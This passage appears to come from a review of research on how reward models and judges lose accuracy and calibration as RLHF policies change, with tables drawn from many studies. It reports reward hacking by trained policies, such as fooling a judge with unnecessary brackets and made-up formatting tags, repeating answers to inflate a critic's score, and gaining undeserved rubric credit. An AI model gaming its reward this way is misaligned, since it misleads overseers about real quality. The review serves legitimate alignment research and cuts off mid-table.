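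A few very bad responses can change this. Suppose the policy trained against the reward model with 79.5% accuracy starts using a trick in 10% of its responses. These responses are 4 points worse than its ordinary ones on average, but the reward model scores them 3 points higher. Accuracy on random pairs is still 65%, yet $G_t$ is about −0.18, so the next update should lower true quality. This can happen because pairwise accuracy measures how many rankings are wrong but does not measure how much worse the preferred response is.

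The experiments in the same paper support using agreement as a guide. Proxies that were more resistant to overoptimization generally agreed with the expert's rewards more closely and for longer. One proxy, trained only to predict the expert's numerical scores without the written feedback, led to overoptimization within 200 steps in every round.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

The most detailed record of calibration during training comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a November 2026 paper by Rudransh Agnihotri and Manasvi Kapoor. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the reward model they tested.

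The reward model is a language model with about 27 billion parameters and an extra output layer. It reads a maths problem and an answer, and returns the probability $p$ that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. The researchers averaged the result over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", because such models tend to favour one position, and then applied a two-parameter correction known as Platt scaling:

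$$r=\sigma\big(a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The parameters $a$ and $b$ were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and then held fixed, so neither could adapt to the policy during training.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, trained with GRPO for 100 steps on competition problems from the MATH dataset. At each step it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 answers per run. A program checked every answer against the answer key and recorded the result, which was not used in training. For comparison, the researchers ran the same experiment with a judge that used the same 27-billion-parameter model, prompt and calibration procedure, but took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions.

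| Measured on the policy's own answers | Decision model | Next-word judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranks the only correct answer of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

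Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. Training with the next-word judge gave 75.5%, but one run of each judge is too little to show which is better. Better ranking could help only to a limited extent, because in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all correct or all wrong.

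Agnihotri and Kapoor conclude that calibration did not deteriorate when the policy changed, but their evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The ECE, Brier score and AUROC pool all 100 steps, which could hide a decline near the end. They also tracked the gap between average reward and true accuracy at each step. It stayed steady, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that gap.

The gap can also stay steady while the policy gets worse. In one experiment, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used the score of a frozen critic, a model that estimates how good a response is, as the reward. The average score stayed within 0.075 of the policy's solve rate for all 257 steps, but accuracy on held-out problems fell. The policy had learned to repeat its answer, and repetitions per response rose from 1.8 to 67.9. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy improved on held-out problems, so it does not seem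 to have suffered from this.

The test was also fairly easy for the judge, which was about 16 times the size of the policy. The run was short, covered only maths, and used one random seed. The policy's average answer on MATH500 grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens (words or pieces of words), but training on the answer key lengthened answers by almost the same amount, so the policy was probably learning to reason at greater length rather than to exploit the judge. The run shows that calibration can hold while a policy improves, but not whether it would hold under the heavier optimization that produces overoptimization.

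The judge's calibration failed on hard problems. A separate 50-step experiment used the 1,758 training problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave answers to these problems an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Its ECE was 0.11 and its AUROC was 0.89. The resulting policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, a difference within the noise.

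The choice of problems caused this overconfidence. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the 50 steps, so there is no sign that this share grew as the policy changed. A change in the proportion of correct answers explains much of the miscalibration. Of the 1,024 answers used to fit $a$ and $b$, 36% were correct. By Bayes' rule, an answer with a 0.50 probability of being correct in that mixture has only a 0.27 probability in one where 17% are correct. The same reasoning fits the main run, where the policy was right much more than 36% of the time and the judge's scores were slightly too low. Calibration is therefore also confounded, because it can drift when the policy gets better or worse at the task, even if the judge can still tell right from wrong as well as before.

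### Runs in which the error grew

Other studies show a fixed reward becoming much less reliable as the policy changes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied verifiers with deliberate flaws, including one that accepted any number close enough to the right one. During training, its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose close to 100%. The verifier's rule never changed, so the whole increase came from the policy moving its wrong answers into the range the verifier accepted.

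The researchers then halved the range, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the false positive rate at the start of training, but the rate still rose close to 100%, and the trained policies were worse. A one-sided range probably teaches a policy to overestimate or underestimate systematically. In another set of experiments, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that showed a particular behaviour, such as using a certain word. The damage depended mainly on how often the untrained policy already behaved that way and how well the behaviour went together with correct answers, two factors that an error rate measured once, before training, does not capture.

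These flaws were artificial. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the natural errors of a language-model verifier that checks responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Every 25 steps, a panel of stronger models judged whether the policy deserved the credit it had newly gained on individual criteria. On medical questions with the weaker of two verifiers, about 39% of the new credit was undeserved at first, and this share rose by about 25 points by the end of training. The pattern was the same for three sizes of policy. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they used a strict rule to combine the panel's verdicts.

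This is one of the few curves that follow a reward's errors through a language model's training run, but it does not prove that the verifier became less accurate. Suppose a policy first gains credit for 100 criteria, 61 of them deserved. Later, the easy improvements run out, and in a period of the same length it gains 22 deserved credits and 39 undeserved ones. The undeserved share has risen from 39% to 64%, although the verifier made the same number of mistakes in both periods. Distinguishing a less accurate verifier from a slowdown in real improvement would require knowing how often the verifier credits a criterion that a response fails to meet.

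When the gold standard is an answer key, the two reward curves are enough to give a lower bound on the judge's error rate. If a judge passes 90% of a policy's answers and only 20% are correct, it has wrongly passed at least 70% of all the answers. Ackermann and colleagues (2026) describe a run where the judge must have made this kind of error. They trained small policies on school maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but without any penalty on the policy's updates, its scores rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to mislead the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. In the same experiment, a larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after it.

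A verifier can also become less accurate because the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably harder to spot. The review also cites a process reward model, which grades individual reasoning steps, that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on.

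### Almost no curves for preference-trained reward models

Most of this evidence concerns judges and verifiers on tasks with right answers or explicit criteria. The distribution-shift explanation mainly concerns reward models trained on preferences, for which there is even less evidence.

Only one curve in Ackermann and colleagues' 2025 paper shows pairwise accuracy falling on the current policy's samples, and it comes from the two-dimensional example with a four-unit network. For language models, the paper and its appendix report the gold score against the number of training samples and against KL divergence, but not the reward model's accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues already had a gold model that had labelled 278,496 pairs, so measuring accuracy would have taken little extra work. The gold score levelled off after about 100,000 samples under ordinary PPO. A loss of accuracy would produce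 this plateau, but so could other causes.

Their 2026 paper comes closer. Ackermann and colleagues measured a reward model's loss on the policy's current summaries, the curve described earlier, and found that it fell late in each period between resets of the KL penalty. However, this loss depends on the size of the score margins as well as on the rankings. A pair that the reward model gets wrong by two points adds 2.13 to the summed loss, but only 0.97 if the policy's responses become so similar that the margin shrinks to half a point. The falling loss may therefore reflect better rankings, more similar summaries or both, and a plot of accuracy would help to separate them. The paper also mentions that with strong gradient regularization, which steers the policy away from places where the score changes abruptly, a weak reward model was more accurate on the policy's responses than on its own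 training distribution.

Raychev and colleagues tried to measure agreement directly. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used them to train story-writing policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs for the judge to compare. They saved each policy's stories every ten steps and later tried to match the trained judge's verdicts with the gold judge's on the same pairs. They could not do this reliably because the stored records did not identify individual prompts and responses, so they did not rely on the resulting percentages.

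The remaining evidence is a pair of Elo curves. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. In one run, a judge with 4 billion parameters that reasons before giving its verdict trained a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 under this judge but fell from 803 to 502 under the gold judge.

Ratings from different judges are not on the same scale, so the difference between 1972 and 502 is meaningless. But the change within each curve can be used to estimate how often that judge would prefer the later policy's story to the earlier one's. The proxy judge would prefer it about 72% of the time, and the gold judge about 15%. If these fitted ratings are right, the two judges must disagree on at least 57% of such pairs, so the proxy judge's accuracy on them is at most 43%, which is worse than guessing.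 This figure covers only comparisons between an early and a late checkpoint. The update depends on comparisons between two stories from the same checkpoint, and the proxy judge's accuracy on those remains unknown. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) also plots proxy and gold reward over training, and such plots have the same limitation.

Any learned gold standard may also be unreliable on the policy's outputs. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on Reddit votes on stories written by people, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Nobody tested it on the policy's stories, which are as new to it as they are to the proxy. If both judges behave differently on unfamiliar text, their disagreement may come from either one, and if they change in the same way, they may keep agreeing after both have become wrong. Raychev and colleagues raise the second possibility, suggesting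 that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from when text no longer resembles their training data. To test this, they propose comparing the gold judge with the model it was fine-tuned from, on pairs of human stories and on pairs from early and late in training. If the two agreed more on the late pairs, the gold standard would be drifting too.

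## Do human labels show the same decline?

Human labels avoid the problem of a drifting gold judge, but they are expensive, so researchers rarely collect them at every checkpoint of a training run. Companies that improve a model in rounds do collect them for each finished version. They pay people to compare its responses, retrain the reward model on the larger dataset and train the next version against it. A company that keeps its old reward models can test them on labels collected after they were trained.

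### Older reward models on newer batches

The newest record of this kind is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two responses. For "static" data, they read an existing conversation and judged its last turn. For "interactive" data, they chatted with the character themselves and judged each turn. The team retrained the reward model on all the data so far each time a new batch of labels arrived. They tested four of these reward models on four batches from late 2024. Each cell below gives pairwise accuracy on static data, then on interactive data.

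| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

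The six cells above the diagonal show the accuracy of reward models on batches they were not trained on. Nie and colleagues summarise these accuracies as roughly 55–60% on static data and 50–55% on interactive data, although one static cell reaches 61.9%. Their highest interactive figure, 66.9%, and the corresponding static figure, 74.2%, come from the December reward model on the December batch, which was part of its training data. Comparing those two figures with the whole 55–60% range would mix different reward models and batches. On the December batch alone, the November reward model scored 61.9% on static data and 54.6% on interactive data, so adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy by 12.3 points on both.

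Each row shows one reward model's accuracy across batches. The September model lost about 15 points on static data and 10 on interactive data as soon as it was tested on the October batch. Harder pairs, noisier labels or any other difference between the batches could have caused this drop. The columns are more informative because each compares different reward models on the same batch. A batch's difficulty cannot explain why a later reward model does 12 points better on it, so the later model must have learned something about that batch that was missing from the earlier data.

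But the losses do not seem to come from a policy that moves steadily away from the reward model's training data. The September reward model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. Fresher data also did not help much at first. On the November batch, the October model scored 55.7% and the September model 55.8%. Only the November model, tested on December, did noticeably better than its predecessors. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch captures fairly distinct preference patterns.

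Another possible explanation is that the test pairs overlapped with the training data, for example because they were other turns of the same conversations. Accuracy would then be high on every batch a reward model had trained on and low on every other batch, however far apart in time. The table's description doesn't mention a held-out split, and accuracy was lower in another experiment in the paper that did use one. Three annotators judged each of a set of pairs from user traffic, and the team trained reward models on part of the set and tested them on the rest. When tested against one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, the pointwise models (the kind in the table) reached only 59–60%, compared with 59% for a baseline without that training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, they reached about 71%, compared with 67% for the baseline. In the batch table, static accuracy is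 72–75% wherever the reward model had trained on the batch. Either cleaner labels or overlap might account for the difference.

### What else changed between Meta's batches

Going by the release dates, Meta put out one new version of the chat model between each batch and the next, so the policy did change. But some of the responses in the pairs did not come from the latest policy, because the team drew them from a pool of models or had a model rewrite responses following experts' instructions.

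The prompts also changed because the team kept collecting new conversations from users. The September version introduced image generation on request, and the next version could generate images without a request, based on the conversation. The annotation questions changed to cover new features and newly noticed failures. Nie and colleagues say they kept the guidelines consistent and adjusted them as little as possible, but one adjustment came after a version released in late November used too many emojis, and it may have affected the December batch. They think the interactive data had more distribution shift or involved a harder task. In interactive data, the annotator's messages and the character's earlier replies become part of the prompt, so a new policy changes the prompts too.

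Before the public launch, Meta also compared each version with the one before it, using both annotators and the reward model. From the second version to the seventh, annotators preferred the new version 50.2–52.5% of the time, while the reward model's preference rate for it was 53.6–57.6%. The reward model's rate was higher for every version, by 2.3 points for the second, 7.2 for the fourth and 4.0 for the seventh. The gap did not keep growing, which fits with the team retraining the reward model in each cycle. Some of the gap may not be reward model error, because annotators' inconsistency pulls their measured preference towards 50%, and the two sets of comparisons did not use the same prompts.

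### When only the policy changes

An older experiment isolates the effect of the policy much better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained several policies against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who had posted. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavier optimization labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually, policies with higher reward model scores tended to produce summaries that labellers liked less. The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the starting policy, while the policies the team used for its main results stayed below 20.

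This is overoptimization with people as the gold standard. The reward model also became very bad at comparing policies, but the experiment did not compare two responses from the same policy.

The paper's appendix includes human comparisons, although it presents them as a study of evaluation metrics. Labellers compared pairs of summaries, first from a supervised model and then from the final policy trained by reinforcement learning, both with 6.7 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues drew both summaries in each pair from the same policy at the same temperature, so that differences in quality between policies would not affect the results. The table gives agreement rates, with one standard error.

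| Both summaries written by | Two labellers | Labeller and 6.7B reward model | Labeller and 1.3B reward model | Labeller and ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 56.9% ± 0.6 |
| Policy after reinforcement learning | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |

The accuracy of the larger reward model, which had trained this policy, fell by 7.4 points. The distribution-shift explanation predicts this decline, and it was measured with human labels on the right kind of pair. But agreement between labellers also fell, by about 10 points. The accuracy of ROUGE, a formula that counts words shared with a reference summary, fell by 7 points, although nobody had trained this policy to score well on it. A measure can therefore lose accuracy on a better policy's outputs without the policy exploiting it.

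A rough correction for label noise is possible. Suppose that every pair has a majority view, and that each labeller departs from it independently and equally often on all pairs. If two labellers agree with probability $A$, and the reward model matches a single labeller with probability $m$, its accuracy against the majority view is

$$a=\frac12+\frac{m-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{2A-1}}.$$

For the larger reward model, this gives 81% on the supervised model's summaries and 77% on the final policy's, so about half of the decline disappears. The smaller one still falls from 77% to 66%. These figures are imprecise because few pairs had more than one label. If the labellers' agreement on the final policy's summaries is moved up or down by one standard error, the larger model's accuracy on them ranges from 72% to 91%, which is compatible with a real decline or with none. The smaller model's ranges from 63%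 to 75%, so it probably got worse. The policy had not been trained against the smaller model, so this decline suggests that small reward models may simply be poor at telling good summaries apart. However, the two reward models learned from the same labels and may share many of their errors.

Both reward models had been trained on some output of this kind. Their training data included more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from an earlier policy trained by reinforcement learning. A reward model trained only on the starting policy's summaries might have done worse.

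### Later pairs are harder to judge

Other projects provide evidence of how much harder the pairs become. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat assistant built at Anthropic, for which the team collected comparisons of helpfulness in three stages. The first 44,000 comparisons came from a model not yet trained by reinforcement learning. Another 52,000 came mainly from the same model with best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 candidates. The last 22,000, which the team called "online" data, came from policies trained by reinforcement learning and updated about once a week for five weeks.

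The final reward model, trained on all three sets, reached 74%, 70% and 67% on held-out pairs from them. Unfamiliar responses are an unlikely reason for the drop, since the model had trained on every kind, although the last set was also the smallest. Bai and colleagues conclude that better responses are harder to tell apart. The larger summary reward model also lost about seven points, so a decline of that size in a frozen reward model would not by itself show that distribution shift had done any harm. In Meta's table, by contrast, static accuracy on each newly added batch stayed between 72% and 74%, with no sign that later batches were harder to learn.

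Meta had recorded the growing difficulty directly a few years earlier, while training Llama 2-Chat, an open chat model released in 2023. Annotators said how strongly they preferred the better response, and the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model on Meta's helpfulness test data depended heavily on the answer:

| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
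| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Over 14 weekly batches, as the chat model improved, the share of near-ties rose a great deal and the share of strong preferences fell. If the four ratings were equally common, average accuracy would be 66%. If strong preferences then fell to 10% of the pairs and near-ties rose to 40%, with the others unchanged, it would be 62% with the same reward model. (These shares are only for illustration.)

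The Llama 2 developers also warned that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it is not trained on responses from the newest version of the chat model, and gave this as their reason for collecting new labels before each round. They cited earlier work for the claim and published no test of an old reward model on a new batch of labels. Llama 2 is therefore better evidence that experienced developers believed in this kind of decline, and changed their procedure because of it, than that the decline occurred, although people often cite it for the decline itself.

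### Calibration at high scores

Bai and colleagues report that reward models become less calibrated as scores rise, and this was one reason for collecting online data. They measured accuracy by score level, and it fell as they restricted the test to pairs in which both responses scored above a higher and higher threshold. Their calibration plot doesn't test whether calibration also falls, because it groups pairs by the difference between the two scores, whatever their level. In that plot, the reward model trained on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

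They give three possible reasons for that fall in accuracy. Telling good responses apart may require more ability, the training data may contain few good responses, and two high-scoring responses may have similar scores. Only the shortage of training data involves distribution shift, and its effect cannot be separated from the others in the plot. Lower accuracy here also doesn't prove that calibration is worse.

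A better test used people's preferences between successive policies. Crowdworkers chatted with two snapshots from the online training run at a time and chose between their replies, and Bai and colleagues turned the choices into Elo ratings. The reward model's scores during training predicted much larger gains than people's choices showed. The team then looked for the source of the discrepancy:

1. They first replaced the scores from training with the reward model's scores on the conversations the crowdworkers had actually had. This removed a significant part of the discrepancy.
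2. They then replaced the scores with the reward model's choice between each pair of replies, and computed Elo ratings from those choices. This made little further difference.
3. What remained was disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same replies.

The paper attributes the part of the discrepancy removed in the first step to "distributional shift", but this shift was in the prompts. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' chats the two snapshots under test had written all the earlier replies. The disagreement left at the end is the evidence for reward model error on the policy's own responses, and it was smaller than the original discrepancy. The second step suggests that the error was in the rankings as much as in the size of the score margins.

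### A test that changes only the policy

None of these projects was designed to measure how a frozen reward model's accuracy depends on the policy, and most changed several other things at the same time.

| Evidence | Policy | Prompts | Annotators and guidelines | Closeness of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, four batches | New version before each later batch; some rewritten responses | New user traffic and new chats | Questions evolved; guidelines mostly stable | Not reported; filtered for differences in length and emojis |
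| Stiennon and colleagues, pairs from one policy | Before and after reinforcement learning | Reddit posts throughout | A repeated check found little drift | Labellers agreed less after training |
| Bai and colleagues, three datasets | No reinforcement learning, best-of-n, then weekly policies | Crowdworkers wrote new ones | Pool of workers changed and probably improved | Harder in later sets |
| Llama 2-Chat, 14 batches | Several rounds of training | Deliberately more complex over time | More annotators joined | Many more near-ties |

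A clean test would follow the checkpoint procedure described earlier, with people in place of the gold model and the same conversation histories for every policy. The experimenters would shuffle the pairs from all the policies together and have one group of labellers judge them during the same weeks, under one set of guidelines, without knowing which policy produced which response. If the labellers became stricter or more careless halfway through, the change would affect every policy's pairs alike.

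Labellers need this kind of control because people's own preferences can be unstable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) measures how this instability affects model accuracy. It fits a separate model to each participant's choices from one session and tests it on the same participant's later sessions, so a change in accuracy cannot come from a change of annotators. As a simpler check, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches, and found that the labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

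Each pair would also need several labels and a rating of how strongly the labeller preferred one response. The experimenters could then estimate label noise for each policy and compare accuracy only between pairs with similar ratings, as with gold margins. To measure how much of any remaining decline was avoidable, they could train a second reward model on separate labels of the latest policy's outputs and test it on the same pairs, as controlled experiments on retraining do.

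With five policies, 1,000 prompts and three labels per pair, the basic test would take 15,000 judgments, far fewer than the 249,356 comparisons in the last weekly batch for Llama 2-Chat.

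## Do new prompts or new responses harm a reward model more?

In most of the projects that collected human labels, the prompts changed along with the policy, so either could have caused a fall in accuracy. Controlled experiments that change only the prompts or only the responses suggest that new responses reduce accuracy more, unless the new prompts belong to a different kind of task.

### Translating one side at a time

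LeVine and colleagues were the first to compare the effects of new prompts and new responses. They tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, on the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

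| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. Accuracy on translated responses was nearly the same in all three languages, between 65.2% and 66.4%.

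All four rows use the same pairs and labels, so the drop in accuracy cannot come from a policy that writes more similar responses, as it can when researchers compare checkpoints. But some of the extra harm from translated responses may come from mistakes by the translation software. A mistake in a summary can obscure the difference between the two summaries or even reverse which one is better, while a mistake in the prompt affects both summaries alike.

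Calibration got worse with translated responses but improved with translated prompts. If the reward model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That would be about 87% in English, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated responses. With translated responses, then, confidence would have hardly changed even though accuracy fell by almost seven points.

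Translation gives only one amount of shift, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability of a change in steps. Accuracy fell as they changed more words, and it fell further when they changed responses than when they changed prompts. When they changed the responses only a little, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so overconfidence was worst slightly outside the training data. With heavier changes, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original summaries. Translated text behaved like text with a change probability of about 15%, where the reward model was overconfident.

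Good calibration at the far end of the shift does not show that the reward model can rank responses there. A reward model that gives two responses almost the same score has a confidence near 50%. If both responses are word salad, its accuracy will also be near 50%, so its ECE will be near zero. LeVine and colleagues also warn that the original labels may no longer hold for such text.

### How far this resembles a changing policy

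LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random word changes represent any real shift. An optimized policy writes fluent text, and the KL penalty keeps it fairly close to the starting policy, so its responses probably resemble the lightly changed summaries more than the heavily changed ones. If the same pattern holds for policy responses, the reward model's confidence is least reliable on the kind of text that ordinary RLHF produces.

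More importantly, translation is unrelated to the reward model's scores. Optimization moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, whereas a shift unrelated to the scores leaves the average error unchanged. Translation therefore measures only the effect of unfamiliarity, and it probably understates the harm from an equally large shift produced by optimization. The recovery in calibration far from the training data would not help much either, because optimization does not push a policy towards regions where scores are low or nearly equal.

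Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tested a more realistic change by using responses from other language models. They trained reward models on 51,200 rows of UltraFeedback, which contains responses from 17 language models, with labels from a gold reward model. One test set had new prompts answered by the same 17 models, and another had the training prompts answered by four different models.

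The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the gold order minus the share ranked in the reverse order. Across reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and several training methods, τ was about 0.55 to 0.73 on new prompts and about 0.45 to 0.63 on responses from new models. Without ties, these values correspond to accuracies of roughly 78–86% and 73–81%, respectively. New responses again did more harm, but some of the difference may be due to harder pairs. If the four new models were closer to one another in ability than the original 17, their responses would have been harder to rank.

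*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested conditions still closer to a real training run. For the response shift, it kept the UltraFeedback prompts and collected new responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, and from a Llama-3-8B model that had gone through further rounds of preference training. GPT-4 labelled the pairs. The further training had changed the policy, though not by optimizing it against the reward model being tested. For the prompt shift, the reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the same labellers judged both sets. The paper reports these results only as a plot, and the two tests use different training data and different judges, so the results can't show which shift is worse, but they do show how two types of reward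 model perform under each.

### Why a new prompt does less damage

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Any score can be split into a part that depends only on the prompt, a part that depends only on the response, and a part that depends on how the two fit together:

$$r(x,y)=a(x)+b(y)+c(x,y).$$

When the reward model compares two responses to the same prompt, the first part cancels:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=b(y_1)-b(y_2)+c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2).$$

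A new prompt may shift the scores of all its responses by the same amount, but this doesn't affect their ranking, best-of-n, or the ideal KL-penalised policy. In that policy, the factor $\exp(a(x)/\beta)$ is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. A new prompt can therefore do harm only through $c$, whereas a new response can do so through both $b$ and $c$.

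A reward model can therefore also be robust to new prompts because it ignores them, in which case changing the prompts would not reduce its accuracy. LeVine and colleagues found that accuracy fell less than they expected even when they replaced the prompts with random words, so their reward model must have ranked many of the summaries without using the posts they summarized. It could do that by rewarding fluency or length, but it could not check whether a summary was faithful to its post.

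*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2025) attributes this to the usual training method, which does not reliably separate preferences that depend on the prompt from features that do not, such as length and format. A policy can exploit those features on every prompt. If a bulleted list adds half a point to $b(y)$ whatever the question, the policy can raise its score everywhere by learning to use bulleted lists.

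### Explicit and implicit reward models

The standard recipe produces an explicit reward model, with an output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. DPO has no such model, but the policy it trains defines an implicit one:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

DPO's implicit score is high for responses that training has made more likely. Some developers use this score to label new pairs, so its accuracy on new responses matters in the same way.

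Lin and colleagues trained both types on three preference datasets, using three base models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, and tested each on its own dataset and on five others. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and also separated changes of wording from changes of subject.

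| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three datasets in turn (Lin and colleagues) | The same dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| | Other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| UltraFeedback (Razin and colleagues) | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths (Razin and colleagues) | The same maths dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
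| | Another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

(The first two rows are averages over the nine combinations of dataset and base model.)

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, explicit and implicit reward models did equally well on familiar data, but the implicit one lost about three points more on unfamiliar data. It also did worse in both controlled tests, under the prompt shift and the response shift. Lin and colleagues also used each type to label new pairs for further rounds of DPO, with prompts that neither had seen. After two rounds, the policy trained on the explicit model's labels had a 13.9% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on the implicit model's labels.

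Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each type of reward model learns. An implicit score adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. Training that makes "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer therefore makes "Certainly" less likely, even though the two words mean the same thing. An explicit score depends on the network's representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

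In one simple experiment, the preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, in four fixed wordings each. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong answer when the wording changed.

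The results for maths and code are less settled. Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback scored ten points higher than explicit ones. Lin and colleagues used the same training data with a single 2-billion-parameter base model, and their explicit reward model scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a public test for reward models, compared with 71.7% for the implicit one. But a policy in training usually answers the same prompts in gradually changing words, and the results in both papers favour explicit reward models for that kind of shift.

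Accuracy on a new dataset also depends on how hard its pairs are, so it is safer to compare reward models on the same test set. Lin and colleagues' results for their smallest base model can be compared this way. On human comparisons of Anthropic's assistants, an explicit reward model trained on that dataset reached 70.4%, one trained on UltraFeedback 58.0%, and one trained on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, 54.2%. But on the Chatbot Arena pairs, the UltraFeedback model did about as well as the one trained on Arena, with 74.4% against 74.1%. Training on data from a different source can therefore lower accuracy by 16 points or not at all. Some of the larger drops may reflect different ideas of what makes a good answer, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and people labelled the other two.

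### When the reward model and policy come from different families

Developers often pick a reward model from a public ranking instead of training their own. In *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether that works. They ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the reward models began as copies of a Tulu model, but three began as copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the pretrained model on which Tulu is built.

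The table leaves out three reward models that the researchers deliberately made worse by reversing labels. "After PPO" is the policy's average score on nine ability tests, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy. "Best-of-16" is the average score on a similar set of tests when the reward model chose among 16 responses from the starting policy.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
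|---|---|---|---|
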